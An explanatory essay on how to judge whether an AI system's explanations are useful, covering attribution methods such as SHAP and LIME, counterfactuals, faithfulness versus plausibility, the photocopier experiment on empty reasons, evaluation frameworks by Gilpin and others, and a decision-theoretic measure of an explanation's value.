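# How to tell whether an AI system's explanation is useful

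## Kinds of AI explanation and the question of usefulness

Explainable AI (XAI) is the branch of AI research that tries to show people why a system produced its output. The output may be a diagnosis, a credit score or a paragraph of text, and the explanation may be a chart, a sentence or a list of numbers. Researchers have built many methods for producing explanations, but they agree much less on how to tell whether an explanation is good, and in particular whether it helps the person who receives it. In *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term*, Gilpin, Paley and colleagues (2022) argue that a system's output can meet a technical definition of "explanation" and still fail to serve its purpose. They propose judging explanations by their role, their audience and the capabilities of the system behind them.

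### Why a trained network is hard to read

Some models need little explaining. A lender that uses logistic regression, a simple statistical model, multiplies each fact about an applicant by a fixed weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability. Anyone can read from the weights how much each missed payment lowers the sum and how much each year in the same job raises it. In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a literature review for a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) point out that people who rely on such a model can understand it and defend it to executives, shareholders and regulators, but lose that ability with deep neural networks.

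A neural network also consists of multiplications and additions, but it can have billions of weights, arranged in layers. Each layer mixes the numbers from the layer before, so after a few layers there may be no single number that stands for income or debt. A training procedure, rather than a person, set the weights, adjusting them a little at a time until the network's outputs fitted a large set of examples. An engineer can print every weight, follow every multiplication, and still not know why the network turned down a particular applicant.

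Complexity is only one of the obstacles on a list by the computer scientist Ed Felten, cited by Mueller and colleagues. The list also includes secrecy (a lender may treat its algorithm as a trade secret), unreasonableness (the algorithm uses defensible information but still reaches unfair decisions) and injustice (people know how the algorithm works but want to know how it is consistent with law or morals). XAI methods mostly address complexity, and even a perfect description of a network's arithmetic would not settle whether the lender should use the network.

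### One refused loan, explained four ways

In an invented example, a lender's model estimates each applicant's chance of repayment from their missed payments and existing debt. The average estimate across all applicants is 0.65, and the lender approves anyone at 0.60 or above. One applicant has missed two payments and owes $14,000. The model's estimate for them is 0.45, so the lender refuses the loan.

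A feature attribution scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output. SHAP, one of the best-known tools for this, borrows its arithmetic from cooperative game theory, where Shapley values divide a team's winnings among the players. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, give the formula as a weighted sum over combinations of features. An equivalent version, which averages over the orders in which the features can be counted, gives feature *i* the score

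$$\text{score}(i) = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\pi} \bigl( v(B_\pi + i) - v(B_\pi) \bigr)$$

Here n is the number of features, π is one of the n! orders in which they can be revealed, B_π is the group of features that come before *i* in that order, and v is the model's prediction when only the features in the brackets are known. The score for feature *i* is the change in the prediction when that feature is revealed, averaged over all the orders. Two features have only two orders. Suppose that knowing only the missed payments takes the prediction from 0.65 to 0.55, and knowing only the debt takes it to 0.60. If the missed payments are revealed first, they lower the prediction by 0.10. If they are revealed after the debt, they lower it by 0.15, from 0.60 to 0.45. The average is 0.125. The same calculation for the debt gives 0.075. The explanation is therefore "missed payments −0.125, debt −0.075",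 and the two scores add up to the whole gap between the prediction for the average applicant and the prediction for this one.

LIME, the other tool most papers mention, calculates its scores differently. The analyst makes many slightly altered copies of the application, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving the most weight to the copies nearest the original. The slopes of the linear model are the scores, which may differ from SHAP's. For images, the features are pixels, and researchers usually display the scores as a heatmap called a saliency map. If the lender's model read a scanned payslip, a saliency map would colour the patches of the scan that most affected the result.

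A counterfactual explanation states how the output would have changed had certain inputs been different. This applicant could be told, "Had you missed no payments, your score would have been 0.62 and we would have approved the loan." Another counterfactual might be equally true, such as "Had you owed $6,000, we would have approved the loan." Because one refusal has many counterfactuals, somebody has to choose which ones go in the letter. A counterfactual gives the applicant a target, whereas an attribution score of −0.125 doesn't show how much improvement would be enough. Participants in *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) repeatedly asked for similar explanations, with a short account of why an outcome occurred and how it might be changed.

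The remaining two kinds belong mainly to language models. Suppose the lender now has one read the whole application file and recommend a decision. Asked why it recommended refusal, the model might write, "Two recent missed payments suggest the applicant would struggle with a new loan." This is a self-explanation, the model's own account, in words, of why it gave an answer. It is the most readable of the four kinds. But the model produces it the way it produces any other text, by predicting one fragment after another, and nothing in that process guarantees that the stated reason is the one that led to the recommendation.

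Researchers can also look inside the language model. As it reads the file, each fragment of text produces a pattern of activity across thousands of internal numbers. Researchers train a second, smaller network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite this activity as a combination of a few patterns from a very large set. Each of these patterns is a sparse autoencoder feature. To label a feature, researchers collect the passages that activate it most strongly and look for what they have in common. The explanation of the refusal might then read, "Features labelled 'late payment' and 'financial distress' were strongly active." But a label is somebody's summary of the examples and can be wrong. Activity alone also doesn't establish that a feature affected the recommendation. To test that, researchers have to suppress the feature and see whether the recommendation changes.

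### Faithful, plausible, useful

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what drove the model's output. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prefer the term correctness in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, and other papers use fidelity. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to people, whether or not it is faithful. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), which studies AI models that grade answers to questions about images, uses the word similarly, to describe how well an explanation reads as a rationale, whether or not its claims match the image. An explanation is useful if it helps someone do what they need to do. Lukassen and colleagues tie usefulness to measurable effects on people's decisions, and some researchers formally define it as an improvement in those decisions.

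An explanation can easily be plausible without being an accurate account of how the model reached its decision. Suppose the lender gives low income as the reason for a refusal. Most applicants would find that plausible, but income isn't one of the model's two inputs. An applicant who spends a year getting a raise and changes nothing else will be refused again.

Gilpin and colleagues describe the opposite case. A saliency map for a model that classifies cancer images may highlight the hospital's name printed on the scan. This makes no medical sense, and a patient could do nothing with it. But the map accurately reflects the model, which has learned to use the hospital as a shortcut, and an engineer can use the map to find this serious fault.

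An explanation can also identify something the model uses without helping readers understand the model. *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025) examined how people interpret the individual words that help a model spot fake reviews. When participants could not make sense of a highlighted word, they ignored it or made up a reason unrelated to the model's behaviour. After a language model supplied conjectures about the broader language patterns behind the words, eight participants began to reason about those patterns instead.

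### The photocopier experiment

Because usefulness takes work to measure, evaluators may be tempted to ask only whether people accept or like an explanation. XAI papers that warn against this often cite *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), which reports an experiment that involved no computers.

In a study by Langer and colleagues, an experimenter in a New York university library approached people who were about to put money in the photocopier and asked to go first, with either 5 or 20 pages to copy. The request took one of three forms. Some people heard only "May I use the xerox machine?" Others heard the same question followed by "because I'm in a rush", which is a real reason. A third group heard "because I have to make copies", which is phrased as a reason but adds no information. Langer and colleagues called this "placebic" information.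 They counted the favour as small if the experimenter had fewer pages than the other person and as large if the experimenter had more. The table gives the share of the 120 people who agreed.

| | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% (of 15 people) | 93% (of 15) | 94% (of 16) |
| Large favour | 24% (of 25) | 24% (of 25) | 42% (of 24) |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one when the favour was small, but no better than giving no reason when the favour was large. Langer and colleagues had predicted this. They expected people to follow a script ("favour plus reason, so agree") when little was at stake, and to consider the reason itself once agreeing would inconvenience them.

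The groups were small, so the gap between 60% and 93% is the difference between 9 people out of 15 and 14 out of 15. One of the two experimenters also knew the hypothesis. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2024), in *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, pooled the small and large favours and got agreement rates of 37.5% for no reason, 50% for an empty reason and 62.5% for a real one. The empty reason's advantage over no reason is 12.5 percentage points, with a standard error (roughly, the typical size of a chance fluctuation) of 11. Gelman considers the study too noisy to be useful.

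Attempts to replicate the photocopier study have had mixed results. Valerie Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, ran three studies at copying machines with somewhat different wordings and did not reproduce the effect. People agreed less often to "because I don't want to wait" than to "because I feel really sick", so they were evidently listening. Langer's team replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not. Heino, Knittle and colleagues (2018), in *Simple and rationale-providing SMS reminders to promote accelerometer use*, found only one published direct replication, from 2009. It showed an effect of about two-thirds of a standard deviation for both empty and real reasons, but its researchers had excluded 34 of 163 participants. Heino and colleagues also ran a trial that sent 280 Finnish students text messages reminding them to wear a motion sensor. Adding a "because"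 made no detectable difference to how long they wore it. This trial differed considerably from the photocopier study, since the students had already agreed to take part and the reasons were not empty.

XAI papers tend to overstate what this experiment shows. Gilpin and colleagues cite it as showing that people are satisfied with empty information if it has the form of an explanation, and Sokol and Vogt (2024), in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, cite it as a famous case of people falsely believing they understand. Langer and colleagues only counted who stepped aside, and did not measure satisfaction or understanding. Their experiment supports the weaker claim that people can go along with a reason for causes unrelated to its content, at least when little is at stake. Their compliance is therefore weak evidence that the reason was any good.

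Other studies provide better evidence for that point. *Whispering sweet nothings*, a review of how sales talk undermines government-required disclosures on home loans, cites studies in which irrelevant neuroscience made psychological explanations more convincing. It also cites evidence that including a mathematical formula raised readers' opinion of a research abstract, except among those with postgraduate degrees in mathematics, science or technology.

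Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, applied the idea of the empty reason to AI. They asked 189 people to choose the best age for various fictional Americans to start claiming Social Security, the US state pension. Everyone practised on ten cases, seeing the right answer after each, and then did ten test cases without help. During practice, one group also got an empty explanation from an "AI agent" (this age produces the most benefits in the long run), another got an informative one (this person will live long, so filing later pays more per month), and a third got none. In the test, the informative group missed the best age by 2.52 years on average, against 3.05 for the empty group and 2.87 for the group with no explanation. Yet the two groups given explanations were about equally satisfied with the agent. The paper's abstract makes the result look clearer than it is.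 The informative group's advantage in accuracy over the group with no explanation could have been due to chance, although it did earn significantly higher bonuses for its answers. The researchers also wrote the explanations themselves, so the experiment tests the satisfaction questionnaire more than any XAI method.

### Three levels of evaluation

If approval is a poor guide, researchers need something else to measure. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts the options into three levels that much of the field still uses.

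Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real users doing their real task. For the loan model, this could mean giving loan officers refused applications with and without explanations and counting how many wrongful refusals they catch. Human-grounded evaluation also uses people but gives them a simpler task. Volunteers recruited online might look at explanations of past decisions and then guess the model's next one. The Social Security study is of this type. Functionally grounded evaluation computes a score without involving people. To test faithfulness, for example, an analyst might blank out the inputs that an attribution ranks highest and check that the model's output changes a lot.

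Researchers tend to use computed scores because user studies are slow and expensive. Sokol and Vogt note that user studies are also hard to rerun with a different design, whereas an analyst can always calculate another metric afterwards. Baer and colleagues report that most machine learning work relies on computed scores and that user studies are comparatively rare. Sokol and Vogt also cite evidence that results from simplified tasks can differ greatly from those of tests with real users on real tasks.

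Some recent studies fit none of the three levels well, because a language model takes the place of the human reader. Lukassen and colleagues used this approach to test written explanations of electricity-demand forecasts. Explanations of this type had earlier scored between 4.0 and 4.8 out of 5 for plausibility, coherence and comprehensibility. The judges, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, did no better on any of five tasks when they had the explanations. On the task of estimating a forecast's error, they were right 41.7% of the time with the attribution scores and the model's error statistics, and 39.2% of the time when a written explanation was added. This is a reason to distrust ratings of how well an explanation reads. Whether human readers would have done better is an open question, and Sokol and Vogt doubt that language models can stand in for them, because so much depends on the setting in which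 people use an explanation.

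## Judging an explanation by its role, its audience and the system behind it

The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky used the term "suitcase word" for a word that means different things to different people. Gilpin and colleagues consider "explanation" a classic example. An AI researcher may use it for any output of a tool like SHAP, while a patient who asks for an explanation may want to know whether to agree to an operation. Researchers often slip from one sense to the other.

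Gilpin and colleagues use their three factors to define "explanation". The functional role is the purpose an explanation serves for someone. The audience is the people who receive it, described by what they know about the subject and about AI. The system's capabilities include the information it can use, especially about its own reasoning.

### A car that hits a wall

The main example is a self-driving car that runs into a wall to avoid a pedestrian. To improve the car, the developer needs to know how it interpreted its inputs, such as which sensor readings it classed as a person. The passenger or owner needs to know that the manoeuvre was meant to save a life. A court needs to know the rules behind the decision so that it can trace the cause and decide who is responsible for the damage.

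Gilpin and colleagues overstate the case when they add that an explanation for one of these roles is useless to people in the others. A court that suspects negligence may well want the sensor data, and a developer who finds that the sensors worked will look at the rules next. But most passengers would learn nothing from a sensor log, and "it was saving a life" doesn't tell the developer what to fix.

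Different audiences can need different explanations even when they ask the same question. Suppose a radiologist, a physician from another specialty and a developer all want to know why a system made a diagnosis from an X-ray. The radiologist can work with visual features of the image, the other physician needs those features interpreted, and the developer wants the network's weights and activity.

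The system's capabilities limit what anyone can truthfully tell these people. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of explicit, readable rules, while a face-recognition network has only the equations attached to its nodes. The car could present the same problem. If one network turns camera images directly into steering commands, there may be no part of it that represents saving a life, and the explanation given to the owner would be a guess. Experiments are needed to find out how much systems can report about their own workings.

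Mueller and colleagues had taken a similar view three years earlier. They hold that whether a text or diagram is an explanation depends on how it interacts with the learner's knowledge and beliefs, the situation, and the learner's goals, rather than on the material alone. They also list ten questions that prompt people to seek explanations, such as "What will it do next?" and "How do I avoid the failure modes?", and match each to a goal. On their account, material is an explanation only if it has a good effect on a particular person, so for the passenger the sensor log would not be an explanation at all. The main factor the 2022 proposal adds is the system's access to its own reasoning.

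### Four properties and four audiences

Gilpin and colleagues then name four properties on which to rate an explanation.

- **Interpretability** is how well the audience can understand the form of the explanation. A doctor may understand a highlighted region on a scan when a patient does not.
- **Accuracy** is the correctness of the explanation itself, as opposed to the correctness of the model.
- **Elaborateness** is depth of detail. A doctor who tells a patient that their diagnosis "looks similar to" another has given a shallow explanation, and a doctor who adds why it looks similar has given a more elaborate one.
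- **Faithfulness** has roughly its usual meaning, but they equate it with completeness.

Accuracy and faithfulness are hard to distinguish here. The saliency map that highlights a hospital's name counts as accurate because it correctly reflects the faulty model, but most papers would call that faithfulness. Saliency maps in general count as unfaithful because they only approximate the network's processing. The definitions make most sense if accuracy means that the explanation's claims are true, and faithfulness means that it captures much of how the model works.

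The table below gives their view of the ideal explanation for each audience.

| Audience and role | Interpretability | Accuracy | Elaborateness | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers (debugging) | Technical language about process and data | Process | Decision trees, process and data | High |
| Users (interaction) | Technical language of the domain | Domain | Features of the decision and the domain | Medium |
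| Stakeholders (confidence) | Stakeholder's goals | Goals | Goals and risks | Low |
| Regulators (responsibility) | Decisions about design and data | Developers' decisions | Developers' decisions and audit trails | High |

Another of their examples is a system that warns of possible heart failure. Its developers look for faults in the data, the choice of features or the training. They can read machine representations and run further experiments, so even a partial explanation may help them, but it has to match what the model does or they will fix the wrong thing.

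The users in the second row are doctors. They want the relevant factors in order of importance, a comparison of the patient's prognosis with those of other patients, and a way to see how the prognosis would change if some of the factors changed. The explanation needs to use medical language but can leave out the network's internals.

"Stakeholders" here means the people a decision affects, in this case the patients. They may know little about medicine or AI and may have to act quickly. Gilpin and colleagues want explanations for patients to build confidence, put the risk in context and guide them towards action.

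Regulators need to review many decisions together, along with the training data and the medical practice built into the system. They also need a record of what people did, since a doctor who ignored a warning may share responsibility for the outcome.

### Nutrition labels, fact sheets and the missing formula

Gilpin and colleagues propose a "nutrition label" for explanations. It would state the intended purpose and give a figure for each of the four properties, so that readers could decide whether to trust the explanation. For example, a method might be "85% faithful", meaning that its explanations fail to match the model 15% of the time. This figure would help a hospital choose between methods, but it would be less useful to a patient, who couldn't tell whether their own explanation was among the 15%.

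The three factors are also meant to form the basis of an "evaluation calculus", but the paper contains no formula for one. The table doesn't provide numbers either. Only its faithfulness column contains levels (high, medium and low), and most of the other entries are topics such as "goals" or "process".

The lack of a formula matters when two explanations have different strengths. Suppose a lender can send either of two letters about a refused loan. Letter A scores 0.9 for interpretability and 0.5 for faithfulness, and letter B scores 0.5 and 0.9. If interpretability gets 70% of the weight, A scores higher overall, by 0.78 to 0.62. If faithfulness gets 70%, B scores higher by the same margin. With the first set of weights, even a perfectly readable letter with no connection to the model (1.0 and 0) would score 0.70, which is higher than B. A minimum score for each property would rule that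 letter out, but somebody would still have to choose the minimum. Other researchers avoid weights by measuring how much an explanation improves people's decisions.

Two years before the nutrition label, Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Explainability Fact Sheets*, had proposed a much longer document and compared it to a food label too. Their template has 36 entries under five headings:

- functional requirements, such as which models and types of data the method works with
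- operational requirements, such as how people interact with it and what they need to know beforehand
- usability, such as whether the explanation is brief and whether the recipient can act on it
- safety, such as whether explanations leak training data or help someone game the model
- validation, by user studies or by synthetic experiments

Three of the entries cover an explanation's intended audience, its function, and its provenance (which parts of the model and data contributed to it). These are close to the three factors in the 2022 proposal.

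Sokol and Flach filled in a sheet for LIME. Other researchers had already found that LIME's explanations were unstable, and Sokol and Flach think a list like theirs could have prevented some of these problems. This is plausible because anyone filling in the sheet has to say whether the method gives the same explanation twice. But the sheets are voluntary and self-reported, and developers have an obvious interest in making their own method look good. Sokol and Flach avoided the word "standard" partly because they couldn't enforce one and partly because enforcement might slow research.

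They also acknowledge that a method can rarely satisfy every entry, and that the right priorities depend on the application. In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) centred their proposal on this point, considering how much each evaluation criterion matters in typical uses of XAI, such as debugging a model or supporting a decision.

In spring 2025, researchers met at Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany, to work on standard ways to evaluate explanations. The seminar's report, Stumpf, Teso and Daly's *Explainability in Focus*, describes how one participant, Timo Speith, reviewed 160 publications and found nearly 250 proposed properties, many of them overlapping or duplicated under different names. The group built on the work of Liao and colleagues but thought it relied too heavily on computed criteria, so they wanted to add human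 ones, such as mental effort and how well a person and an AI perform together.

The seminar addressed the problem of weights by dropping criteria that don't matter for the job. An auditor needs to understand the system and needs explanations that are faithful, stable across similar cases and available for as many cases as possible. How well the auditor and the system perform as a team is irrelevant. For someone improving a model, the main result is whether the model gets better, and the satisfaction of its eventual users matters less. Stumpf and colleagues add that an experiment needs a group that works without explanations as well as a before-and-after comparison, because that group might improve the model just as much. This approach is more specific than a nutrition label, but the seminar produced designs for experiments and no results.

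### Trusted without being trustworthy

A system is trusted if people are willing to depend on it, and trustworthy if it deserves that. Gilpin and colleagues warn that people may trust an untrustworthy system because of its marketing, because experts appear to trust it, or because it has a fluent conversational interface. They compare explanations that produce unearned trust to "dark patterns", which are interface designs that trick people into acting against their own aims.

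Yet their table pairs low faithfulness with the goal of confidence. Read literally, this looks like a dark pattern, because an explanation that has little to do with the model could make patients confident in the model whether or not it was any good.

Sokol and Flach split faithfulness into soundness, which is how truthful an explanation is about the model, and completeness, which is how much of the model's behaviour it covers. The statement "The car turned to avoid a person" is very incomplete because it leaves out almost everything about how the car works, but it is sound if detecting the person made the car turn. If the car instead turned because it mistook a shadow for a lorry, and the person just happened to be nearby, the same statement would be false and would reassure the owner about a car with a dangerous fault.

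The table and the warning are compatible if "low faithfulness" allows an explanation to leave things out but not to be false. Gilpin and colleagues equate faithfulness with completeness, which supports this reading, although it isn't explicit in the table.

Even a true explanation can mislead someone who takes it to cover more than it does. The car's owner might conclude that the car will always spot pedestrians, including at night. *Explaining Explanations* (2018), an earlier paper with Gilpin as first author, calls it "fundamentally unethical" to use a simplified description to increase trust if users can't understand the limits of the simplification. It proposes letting people ask for more detailed and complete versions. Sokol and Flach suggest stating the conditions under which an explanation holds.

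*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) found that people were likely to misinterpret explanations when they struggled to identify what was missing. It argues that a disclaimer about an explanation's limits may not fix this, because explanations differ so much in scope and content. It suggests combining several complementary explanations, though future studies would need to test whether that works.

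Some researchers are more willing to give up accuracy. Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, contrasts descriptive explanations, which stay as close to the model as their format allows, with persuasive ones, which give up some of that closeness to suit the user. Herman leaves open when this becomes unethical. Mueller and colleagues note that inaccurate explanations sometimes work better for some users and purposes, and that a person may prefer a simple, even misleading explanation that helps them avoid mistakes. For example, an owner who is told that their self-driving car "can't see in fog" will drive it themselves in fog, even if its radar still works a little. This falsehood seems defensible because it makes the owner more cautious, so the example doesn't support falsehoods that make people trust a system more.

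The goal in the table also needs changing, because confidence is only a good result if the system deserves it. The Dagstuhl group separates trust, which is a relationship and hard to measure, from reliance, which is behaviour that researchers can observe. In one of its study designs, nurses choose which patient should get a free intensive-care bed, then see an AI system's ranking and choose again. Nurses over-rely on the system if they follow it when it is wrong, and under-rely on it if they ignore it when it is right. By this measure, an explanation that makes nurses doubt a bad ranking succeeds, even though it would fail if judged by a questionnaire about confidence. Gilpin and colleagues list risks as well as goals in the stakeholder row, so they presumably wanted more than reassurance.

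### One person, several roles

The proposal treats role and audience as separate factors, but the table ties each audience to a single role. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) had criticised earlier schemes for this kind of pairing. One person can play several roles, and their needs can change as they get used to a system. One label can also cover people who need different explanations. For example, some schemes call both doctors and patients "consumers" of a model.

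Suresh and colleagues therefore describe what people know separately from what they need. Knowledge can be formal (from textbooks), instrumental (from using tools) or personal (from experience). Needs come in three levels. At the top are the long-term goals of understanding and trusting the model. Below them are seven objectives:

- debugging or improving the model
- checking that it complies with rules
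- deciding how to act on its output
- justifying those actions
- finding out how it uses one's data
- learning about the subject
- contesting a decision

Specific tasks are at the bottom level, and one task can serve several objectives. A doctor may check how reliable a prediction is to decide how much weight to give it. The patient may want the same check as evidence that the decision was wrong. Debugging can also involve the people who live with a system's errors, since they may be better placed than developers to notice them.

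Suresh and colleagues were able to use the framework to describe the people and needs in all 58 papers they coded. This shows that its vocabulary is broad enough, but not that designers who use it produce better explanations.

The car example shows the problem with assigning each person a single role. Suppose the owner is a software engineer who was hurt in the crash and sues the manufacturer. Right after the accident, one sentence about the pedestrian may be all they want. For the lawsuit, they need the rules and the sensor data, and they have the training to read them. Under the table, they would get a low-faithfulness explanation because they are a stakeholder, but in court they need the high faithfulness reserved for regulators and developers. It would be better to base the requirement on what the person is doing at the time, and to use the stricter level when two tasks overlap. The table's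 rows would then be useful defaults when nothing else is known about the reader.

### Judging explanations by what people do with them

Interpretability research tries to explain how neural networks behave. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) worry that much of this research has had little practical effect. They call a piece of work actionable if its insights guide actions towards some goal outside interpretability itself, and they define an action as a decision that people would not otherwise have made.

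One way to judge research that explains AI systems is to rate the action it proposes on concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely the researchers describe the action, from "could inform safety research" at the bottom to exact instructions at the top. Validation is how much evidence there is that the action helps. Methods for editing facts stored in a language model score high on both, because researchers have specified the edits and tested them.

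Like Gilpin and colleagues, they have a table of audiences, but each of its five rows contains an example of an action:

| Audience | Example action | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers and researchers | Curate training data, remove or enhance a behaviour | Analysis of individual data points, methods for changing behaviour |
| Deployment engineers | Debug failures in one application | Explanations of model errors |
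| Domain experts | Check the reasoning, refine how they work | Explanations in terms of the domain's own features |
| End users | Trust or override an output | A broad rationale in everyday terms, controls for steering the model |
| Policymakers and auditors | Enforce compliance | Summaries of the whole system |

This is an improvement because an experimenter can check whether end users override the right outputs, whereas it is unclear how to score an explanation on "goals". Orgad and colleagues also want researchers to test any method that is supposed to help change a model's behaviour against simple alternatives, such as rewording the prompt, and not only against other interpretability methods.

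Actionability has its own weaknesses as a measure. An explanation can be valuable without changing a decision. A court may study the car's rules and reach the same verdict it would have reached anyway, but now with good grounds. A changed decision also isn't necessarily a better one. People in the photocopier experiment acted on a reason with no content, so judging an explanation still depends heavily on the validation scale. Another objection comes from David Bau, who defends curiosity-driven research because nobody can predict which techniques will turn out to be useful. Orgad and colleagues accept this and say that not all work has to be actionable right away.

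They also treat understandability and faithfulness as independent. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to language models' self-explanations, which they describe as highly plausible, questionably faithful and potentially very actionable. They write that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon." On this view, faithfulness is necessary but not enough, because a faithful explanation may be too technical for anyone to use.

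The condition is hard to reconcile with Herrewijnen and colleagues' recommendation, in the same paper, to treat self-explanations as arguments for people to evaluate and not as faithful accounts of the model's reasoning. For instance, a language model might set out the clinical evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to a doctor. If the doctor can check that evidence, it hardly matters whether it determined the model's output.

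Whether an explanation has to be faithful seems to depend on what the person is relying on. The doctor relies on the medical evidence, but an applicant who pays off a debt because a lender's letter gave it as the reason for rejection is relying on the model to respond to the change. If the letter was wrong, paying the debt may not get them the loan. Engineers who change a model based on an explanation are in the same position, as are many patients, because they can't check the medical argument themselves. This is another reason not to accept a false explanation in the stakeholder row.

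Checking whether a self-explanation meets the condition is also difficult. The usual test, which blanks out the inputs the explanation cites, is unreliable here. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a language model can give different answers to the same prompt, and that deleting a comma can change its answer. A model may also still predict a review's sentiment after every word that expresses it has been removed. They recommend that evaluators allow for these effects, but offer no new metric or experiment.

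## Usefulness as improvement in a decision

A researcher can give an explanation to one group of people, withhold it from another, and compare how well the two groups decide. The difference is hard to interpret without knowing how much improvement was possible. A gain of two percentage points is more impressive if a perfect reasoner could have gained three than if it could have gained thirty. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) uses decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty, to calculate the possible improvement.

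### The parts of a decision

Their framework asks the researcher to write down the decision before testing any explanation. It has four main parts:

- The state, *s*, is the fact that matters and that the decider doesn't yet know.
- The action, *a*, is what the decider chooses.
- The utility, *u(a, s)*, is the score for taking action *a* when the state is *s*.
- The signal, *v*, is everything the decider sees before choosing. By default this means the features of the case, the model's prediction and the explanation.

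The researcher also needs data on how often each signal occurs with each state. In the main example, a doctor decides whether to order a biopsy, and the state is whether the patient has the disease. A biopsy scores 1 if the disease is present and 0 if it isn't. No biopsy scores a fixed value in between, here 0.5, so a biopsy is the better choice when the chance of disease is above 50%.

Suppose a certain sign appears on the X-rays of 40% of patients, and that 85% of patients with the sign have the disease, compared with 10% of those without it. These figures are invented. An ideal decider knows them and always picks the action with the highest expected score. Without seeing the X-rays, they would biopsy nobody and score 0.50, because biopsying everyone would score only 0.40, the share of all patients who have the disease. With the X-rays, they would biopsy exactly the patients with the sign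 and score 0.4 × 0.85 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.64.

In general, the ideal decider's score with a signal V is

$$R_V = \mathbb{E}_{v}\Bigl[\max_a \mathbb{E}\bigl[u(a,s) \mid v\bigr]\Bigr]$$

The inner part is the expected score of the best action after the decider sees a particular signal, and the outer part averages this score over all possible signals. With no signal, the formula reduces to R_∅, the score of the best single action for everyone.

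Real doctors do worse than this. Suppose a doctor biopsies 75% of the patients with the sign and 25% of those without it, for a score of 0.545. A heatmap then draws the doctor's eye to the right part of the X-ray, which changes these rates to 90% and 10% and raises the score to 0.602. Guo and colleagues define three values, which in this example are as follows.

| Value of the explanation | Formula | Biopsy example |
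|---|---|---|
| Theoretic | R_X − R_∅ | 0.64 − 0.50 = 0.14 |
| Human-complementary | R_X − R_A | 0.64 − 0.545 = 0.095 |
| Behavioural | B − B₀ | 0.602 − 0.545 = 0.057 |

R_X is the score of an ideal decider who sees the features of the case. R_A is the score of an ideal decider who sees only what the doctor decided without the explanation. B and B₀ are the doctor's actual scores with and without the explanation. The heatmap achieved 0.057 of a possible 0.095, or 60%.

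The theoretic value depends only on the decision, not on any particular explanation. Guo and colleagues intend this because it lets researchers drop a hopeless task before recruiting anyone. To compare explanations, they split this value into the part an ideal decider could get from the explanation alone and the part that also requires the features.

The human-complementary value measures information that is missing from people's decisions, but not information that they have and misuse. In the example, R_A equals the doctor's own score, because an observer who saw only the doctor's choices could do no better than to follow them. But suppose another doctor has misread the guideline and biopsies only the patients without the sign. That doctor scores 0.26. An observer who knew about the mistake could reverse every choice and score 0.64, so the human-complementary value is zero, even though the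 doctor's mistake urgently needs correcting.

Behavioural value can also be negative. If the heatmap made the doctor keener on biopsies in general, raising the rates to 90% and 40%, the score would drop to 0.530.

Guo and colleagues estimated these quantities from real chest X-rays, using blood tests to establish which patients had heart trouble. The theoretic value was about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the baseline score. Similar past cases carried more information on their own than LIME or SHAP scores did, but no type of explanation by itself added much to the doctors' decisions. A set of rules applied to radiology reports stood in for the doctors, so the study demonstrates the method but is poor evidence about physicians. A companion paper, *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025), reports that people improved more over working alone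 when the AI model had more information that complemented their own.

### The choice of utility

All three values change with the scoring. If leaving a patient alone scored 0.9 instead of 0.5, an ideal decider would never order a biopsy, because the chance of disease is only 85% even when the sign is present. The theoretic value would then be zero, and there would be no reason to provide an explanation.

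In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), participants decided whether to deny parole, either alone, with AI help, or with AI help and an explanation of the system's fairness. Their accuracy was similar in the three conditions, at 60.2%, 59.4% and 59.8%. But denials of parole were correct significantly more often with the fairness explanation than in either of the other conditions. The explanation would therefore be useful to someone who worries mainly about wrongful denials, but not to someone who counts all errors equally.

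When people can't agree on the utility, Guo and colleagues suggest calculating the value under each scoring rule in a family and taking the lowest. This seems too strict. In the biopsy example, the lowest value is zero because the family includes rules under which the sign never changes the decision. They also suggest checking whether one explanation carries at least as much information as another under every rule. This avoids the problem, but in many pairs neither explanation will pass that test.

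### Why an ideal reasoner needs no explanation

Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation of the usual kind is worth nothing to an ideal decider. The argument runs like this:

1. A fixed procedure produces the explanation from the features of the case and the model's prediction.
2. The decider already has those features and that prediction.
3. The decider knows how features, predictions and explanations relate to the state across all cases, and can calculate anything at no cost.
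4. By the first premise, only one explanation is possible for a given set of features and a given prediction. A decider who has both could have worked out the explanation, so seeing it leaves their estimate of the state unchanged.
5. With the same estimate, the decider takes the same action and gets the same expected score.

The same reasoning applies to the prediction, which the decider could also have worked out if they have everything the model had. The formal proof relies on a 1953 theorem by the statistician David Blackwell, which implies that processing a signal can't make it more informative to someone who uses signals perfectly.

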